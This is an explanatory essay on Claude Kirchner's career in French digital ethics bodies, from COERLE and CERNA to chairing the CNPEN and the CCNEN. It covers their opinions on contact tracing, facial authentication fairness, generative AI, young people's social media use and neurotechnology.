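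Kirchner's description of COERLE in the annual report covers its size, task and method, but mentions no rule on the chair's independence, such as a ban on managers or a duty to withdraw from certain cases. Inria has continued to choose a chair from its own staff. In September 2025 the chair was Mireille Régnier, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). Régnier is a research director, which in France is a senior grade of researcher and not in itself a management post, so the overlap of 2012 to 2014 raised a stronger concern about independence.

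After a 2020 seminar at which Kirchner was one of the speakers, a scientific council at the CNRS cited COERLE as a possible model for other ethics committees. The independence of COERLE's chair mattered less for a project like HomeAssist, which also needed approval from elsewhere, than it would for one that only COERLE examined.

### CERNA and the CCNE

CERNA, the commission on research ethics in digital science, had the task of working out what researchers in general should do about robots or personal data. COERLE was not designed for this, though it could judge a particular experiment. After their studies of 2010, Inria and the CNRS chose to share a commission through Allistene rather than each create their own, and Allistene set up CERNA at the end of 2012.

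Dauchet, its first chair, illustrates the need for such a body with a case from the Netherlands. In the 1930s the Dutch authorities recorded the population's religion on IBM punched cards to fund religious groups fairly, and the records later helped the Nazi occupiers. Dauchet accepts that informers with paper and pencil might have led to the same result, but still holds that those who develop a technology cannot disclaim responsibility for what others may do with it.

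Dauchet also did not want computer scientists to settle these questions alone, because the public would rightly suspect them of setting themselves up as "high priests" of information if they announced what was ethical in the use of big data. Half of CERNA's 19 members therefore came from law, philosophy, sociology and related fields. One member represented the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and another represented the CCNE. Members served three-year terms, renewable once. This made CERNA more independent of any single institute than COERLE was, although the research bodies had created it.

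CERNA modelled its mission on that of the CCNE, an advisory body that studies a question, on request or on its own initiative, and then publishes an opinion. It did not approve or reject projects. Its first two referrals concerned robotics and the use of digital data in research, and the second led to the question of what anonymity still means. Kirchner was a member of CERNA in this period. The commission dealt with research and its applications. It considered the public's use of technology too large a subject, so it would not discuss, for example, whether Facebook was a good thing.

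In the 2022 collection, Dauchet recalls that CERNA could not confine itself to the research world because inventions moved so fast from the laboratory into daily life. CERNA also struggled at first to produce opinions, because the subjects were vague and attracted little public attention. Its dozen or so open study days drew about a thousand people in all, and over time more of them came from companies, public administration, associations and the press.

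Kirchner's COERLE post ended in 2018, and that year Kirchner succeeded Dauchet as chair of CERNA, serving until 2020. Kirchner was also a member of the CCNE from 2017 to 2023. The immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, who became the CCNE's president in January 2017, recounts in the collection by Germain and colleagues that he wanted members who understood digital technology because it was changing medicine. He also put the subject on the agenda of the national consultation on bioethics. Dauchet describes Delfraissy's welcome to CERNA in 2018 as decisive. Kirchner was chairing CERNA and sitting on the CCNE when the CNPEN was created under the CCNE's auspices in December 2019.

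## How did Kirchner come to chair France's digital ethics committee, and what has Kirchner argued there?

The CNPEN grew out of France's national strategy for artificial intelligence. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had recommended a digital ethics committee in a 2018 report to the government. That September, the CCNE offered in its Opinion 129 to help set one up. In July 2019, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Delfraissy, as the CCNE's president, to launch a pilot.

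Philippe asked the pilot committee to produce first contributions on the ethics of digital technology and AI, and to work out how France should organise public debate on the subject, according to the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), a collection of its early texts. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that the first plenary meeting would take place on 4 December 2019. By February 2020 the committee had 27 members, all volunteers, including computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, doctors, an entrepreneur, a member of parliament and a member of the CNIL. Among them was Gilles Dowek, who had developed theorem proving modulo with Kirchner.

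It isn't clear who chose Kirchner to lead the committee. In the collection by Germain and colleagues, Delfraissy recalls creating it quickly with help from the research community, "en particulier d'Inria" (in particular from Inria), but doesn't say how its head was chosen. The CNPEN's founding announcement only names Kirchner. Because Philippe had given the CCNE the job of forming the committee, Delfraissy probably made or at least approved the choice. Kirchner was an obvious candidate, with posts at both CERNA and the CCNE, from which the new committee took members.

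Philippe also sent the committee three questions:

- Chatbots: how open their makers are about the data they collect, and whether they use chatbots to influence people.
- Autonomous cars: how to balance automation with human control, and how to share responsibility between manufacturer, insurer and user.
- Medical diagnosis: what doctors risk if they ignore an algorithm's advice, and how to keep a human check on the decision.

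The committee could choose further subjects itself. It was due to report in early 2021 so that the CCNE could advise on a permanent body, but the government did not create one until May 2024.

### The values in software

In *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics*, a signed essay published that February, Kirchner (2020) explained why France needed such a committee. The essay starts from the view that information is no less important than matter, energy or life. Kirchner describes humans as "biological information processing systems", though not only that, and says they now interact constantly with digital ones. Much of the rest of the essay does not depend on this description of humans.

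Kirchner's central claim is that machines, networks, protocols and software contain values and design choices. People encounter these whenever they use a smartphone or deal with a government office online. Kirchner wants the public to be able to ask what the values are, who decided their priority, and how developers put them into practice. For example, an office that accepts only online applications has put its convenience ahead of access for people without a computer, even if nobody there discussed it in those terms.

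On this account, the committee's job is to help people form their own opinions about such choices. Kirchner conceded that finding a way to include everyone concerned would be "a challenge".

Kirchner also distinguished ethics from law, which are related but can lead to opposite conclusions. Legislators have to decide, but ethics can offer them an analysis of the values at stake. Digital technology makes this more urgent, and Kirchner cites the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" to explain why. Software can allow or prevent an action as effectively as a statute does. An application can also reach millions or even billions of people before a parliament has debated it, and by then its design may have become a de facto standard that the law has to work around. This argument also implies a difficult task for the committee, which has to publish its opinions before such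 a standard is established.

### The pandemic

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, soon after the committee began its work. A week later, the committee decided on its own initiative to examine the ethics of digital technology in the crisis. In a signed foreword to its first bulletin, on 7 April, Kirchner warned that choices made to get through the epidemic would affect people's lives for years. The committee would therefore look both at emergency measures that departed from shared values and at how to return to those values afterwards.

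Kirchner (2020), in *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, described the results to a European forum of ethics councils that November. The committee wanted any system that tracked individuals to have a fixed legal time limit and to stop tracking automatically when that limit was reached. It also wanted developers to collect as little data as possible, public authorities to certify the apps, and people who had joined voluntarily to be able to leave and have their data deleted. The automatic switch-off is a good example of a value built into software, because the authorities would have to make a new decision to continue tracking people.

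On access, the committee also recommended that telephone operators lift the limits on cheap subscriptions during a crisis and that public services provide a helpline staffed by people. On 30 April the government asked the committee about the tools it planned to use as the lockdown ended. The committee replied two weeks later that trusted third parties should audit the tools and that testing should continue for as long as the tools were in use. It also pointed out that confidentiality is harder to guarantee when anonymised and non-anonymised systems work together. In July it published bulletins on disinformation and telemedicine.

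Kirchner assessed those seven months as "Good impacts but can (should!) be better". Subjects still to study included security, justice, work and learning.

Two years into the committee's work, Éric Germain, Kirchner and Catherine Tessier described it in the introduction to their 2022 collection as an experiment that had had to reconcile urgent requests with scientific rigour. Its members had signed a manifesto calling for a permanent committee, whose independence they considered essential. In his own chapter, Kirchner returns to the idea that humans and digital systems both process information, and concludes that people need to question how the two combine and keep control of the combination.

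### Fairness in facial authentication

In *Operational Fairness for Facial Authentication Systems* (2022), Gornet, Kirchner and Tessier looked for design choices of this kind in a working program. Facial authentication checks whether the face in front of a camera matches a stored record of someone's face. Researchers had long attributed unfairness in such systems to training data, because a program trained on too few faces from one group makes more mistakes with that group. The three wanted to know whether a developer's other decisions also mattered.

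They built their own neural network and investigated seven of these decisions. They counted the network as fair if everyone had the same chance of being recognized in similar conditions. To compare two groups, they calculated a 90% confidence interval for each and treated the difference as significant if the intervals did not overlap.

Some of the results were unexpected. Choosing training images at random gave fairer results than prioritizing certain under-represented people. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, improved performance overall, including for minority groups, but widened the gaps between groups.

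The threshold for accepting a match strongly affected errors. If it is too loose, the system accepts impostors, and if it is too strict, it rejects people it should recognise. Gornet and colleagues concluded that the right setting depends on which mistake does less harm to the people involved. Someone has to make that moral judgement before the program can run.

These results come from one research system and may not carry over to commercial ones, but they support the essay's more general claim, because two developers with the same data could produce systems that treat people differently. The article also criticises international recommendations on AI ethics for listing principles without explaining how to implement them, and for rarely stating that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. This criticism is relevant to any committee that writes recommendations, including Kirchner's.

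### Generative AI

Kirchner does not seem to have published a personal view of generative AI. The essay, the talk, the book and the fairness article all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the statements quoted in the committee's 2025 and 2026 press releases, Kirchner doesn't mention the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, or the risk of an AI catastrophe. This omission doesn't show what Kirchner thinks about either.

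The CNPEN took a collective position in its *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023). The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had asked for the opinion in February 2023, and the committee adopted it on 30 June. Kirchner belonged to the working group but was not one of its three rapporteurs.

The committee dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. It called this an "unattainable" horizon and argued that companies used it to avoid concrete problems and to strengthen their position in negotiations over regulation. AI has advanced so far since 2023 that "unattainable" now looks much too confident, but the committee could still be right about the companies' motives.

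The CNPEN's main worry was how fast generative AI was being adopted. Drawing on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, it located the ethical problem in the gap between the growing power of technology and people's ability to foresee its consequences. It therefore urged businesses and public authorities to adopt generative AI at a cautious pace, and said schools should wait for studies of its effects on learning. It wanted regulators to treat any foundation model (a large model on which other systems are built) on the market as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. But it also asked developers not to restrict their models more than the proven risks justified.

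### The permanent committee

The decree of May 2024 set up the CCNEN as an independent advisory body that can choose its own subjects or take requests from public authorities. It had no president until 25 February 2025, when Macron appointed Kirchner for three years, renewable once. Twenty members, ten women and ten men, followed in September, 16 months after the decree.

Government ministers proposed seven of the twenty, according to the list published by the CCNEN. Academies, research bodies, the highest courts, the CNIL and other institutions put forward the rest. Six, including Germain and Tessier, had served on the pilot committee.

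The CCNEN and the CCNE issued two joint texts in early 2026. The first, CCNE et CCNEN's *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (2026), is a declaration of 23 February on young people and social networks. It cites a finding by France's media regulator that more than four in five people aged 11 to 17 use at least one large online platform daily. The two committees objected above all to recommendation algorithms that keep users engaged by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They extended the criticism to generative AI and to "AI companions", programs that offer users a continuing personal relationship.

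The committees proposed that states require protective default settings for young people and simple controls over recommendations. They made designers alone responsible for this, not users or their parents. A conference programme from Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026) lists Kirchner as chair of an afternoon session that included a panel on AI companions and their regulators.

CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) followed on 7 April. It concerns devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. Kirchner had opened an ethics day on the subject the previous October at Inserm, the national medical research institute. The committees saw real hope for people with neurological diseases or disabilities. They considered the benefits uncertain at work, in education and in leisure, where companies might offer the devices to improve performance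 or well-being.

They recommended banning invasive devices, such as implants, except for medical purposes. They also wanted the law to treat neural data as sensitive personal data, prevent employers from using it to discriminate, and give children special protection. Kirchner's own statement was more general: "L'innovation doit demeurer au service de la personne humaine" (innovation must remain in the service of the human person).

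This appears to be the CCNEN's latest opinion as of early December 2026. On 10 November, a separate independent commission gave Macron a report on generative AI and vulnerability, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). Gènéthique's *Hervé Chneiweiss, prochain président du CCNE* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Élysée announced Macron's plan to appoint Chneiweiss as the next president of the CCNE, which manages the CCNEN's administration and finances.

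### Does ethics help progress?

When the government named the CCNEN's members, Kirchner said that ethics was "une aide au progrès, bien au contraire d'un frein" (a help to progress, quite the opposite of a brake). In February 2025, the CCNEN had already predicted that it could show how ethics, responsibility, competitiveness and lasting innovation reinforce one another.

Kirchner's own experiment only partly supports this claim. When Gornet and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how quickly the network adjusts during training, the best-performing model was also the fairest. But when they changed a setting called the margin, making the system fairer slightly worsened its performance. The committees' recommendations can also hold companies back. A company that wants to sell brain implants to healthy customers would have to stop, and a business that follows the 2023 opinion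 will adopt generative AI more slowly.

Kirchner could answer that progress means benefit to people, and the April statement suggests this is the intended sense. Under that definition, a ban on harmful implants does not impede progress. But the claim then becomes true almost by definition, and a company can no longer infer from it that ethics will require no sacrifice.

The CCNEN also makes a stronger argument, based on trust. A contact-tracing app is of little use if few people install it, and people may be more willing to install it if they know it will switch itself off. This is plausible, but Kirchner's 2020 talk included no evidence that the committee's safeguards had persuaded anyone.

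Delfraissy welcomed Kirchner's appointment in 2025 as a sign of France's ambition to make ethics "un levier d'influence et de souveraineté" (a lever of influence and sovereignty). A committee with that purpose might be tempted to judge French technology too leniently. Germain had already warned in the 2022 collection against a "marketing" ethics designed to reassure. The committee is open to that suspicion because its president and members owe their posts to the head of state and the prime minister.

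The CCNEN replies that its members are unpaid and act independently of the institutions that proposed them. Its power to choose its own subjects also supports its claim to independence. The committees' recommendations are better evidence, since a ban on non-medical implants and strict rules for foundation models would bind French companies as much as foreign ones.

It is harder to judge whether the opinions are useful. The dates given by the CNPEN and in Kirchner's talk at least show whether the committee could keep up with the technology, a requirement set out in the 2020 essay.

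| Subject | Request | Opinion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | April 2020 | May 2020 | 2 weeks |
| Generative AI | February 2023 | June 2023 | 4 months |
| Autonomous cars | December 2019 | May 2021 | 17 months |
| Chatbots | December 2019 | September 2021 | 21 months |
| Medical diagnosis | December 2019 | November 2022 | Nearly 3 years |

The committee responded quickly when a minister needed an urgent answer, but it took much longer on its three original questions, partly because of the pandemic. Its opinion on chatbots still came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and the committee could reuse parts of it in 2023. The opinion on generative AI came out seven months after ChatGPT's release, when the public was already using ChatGPT.

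In June 2026 Germany's ethics council rejected a general ban on social media for minors, which Atlantico's *Majorité numérique* (2026) described as a challenge to the foundations of the French bill on the subject. The French committees' declaration four months earlier had set out the conflict between protecting young people and letting them become independent, but took no position on a ban. Not taking a position fits Kirchner's view that ethics should inform legislators and leave the decision to them, but it gave French legislators less guidance than the German council's answer did.
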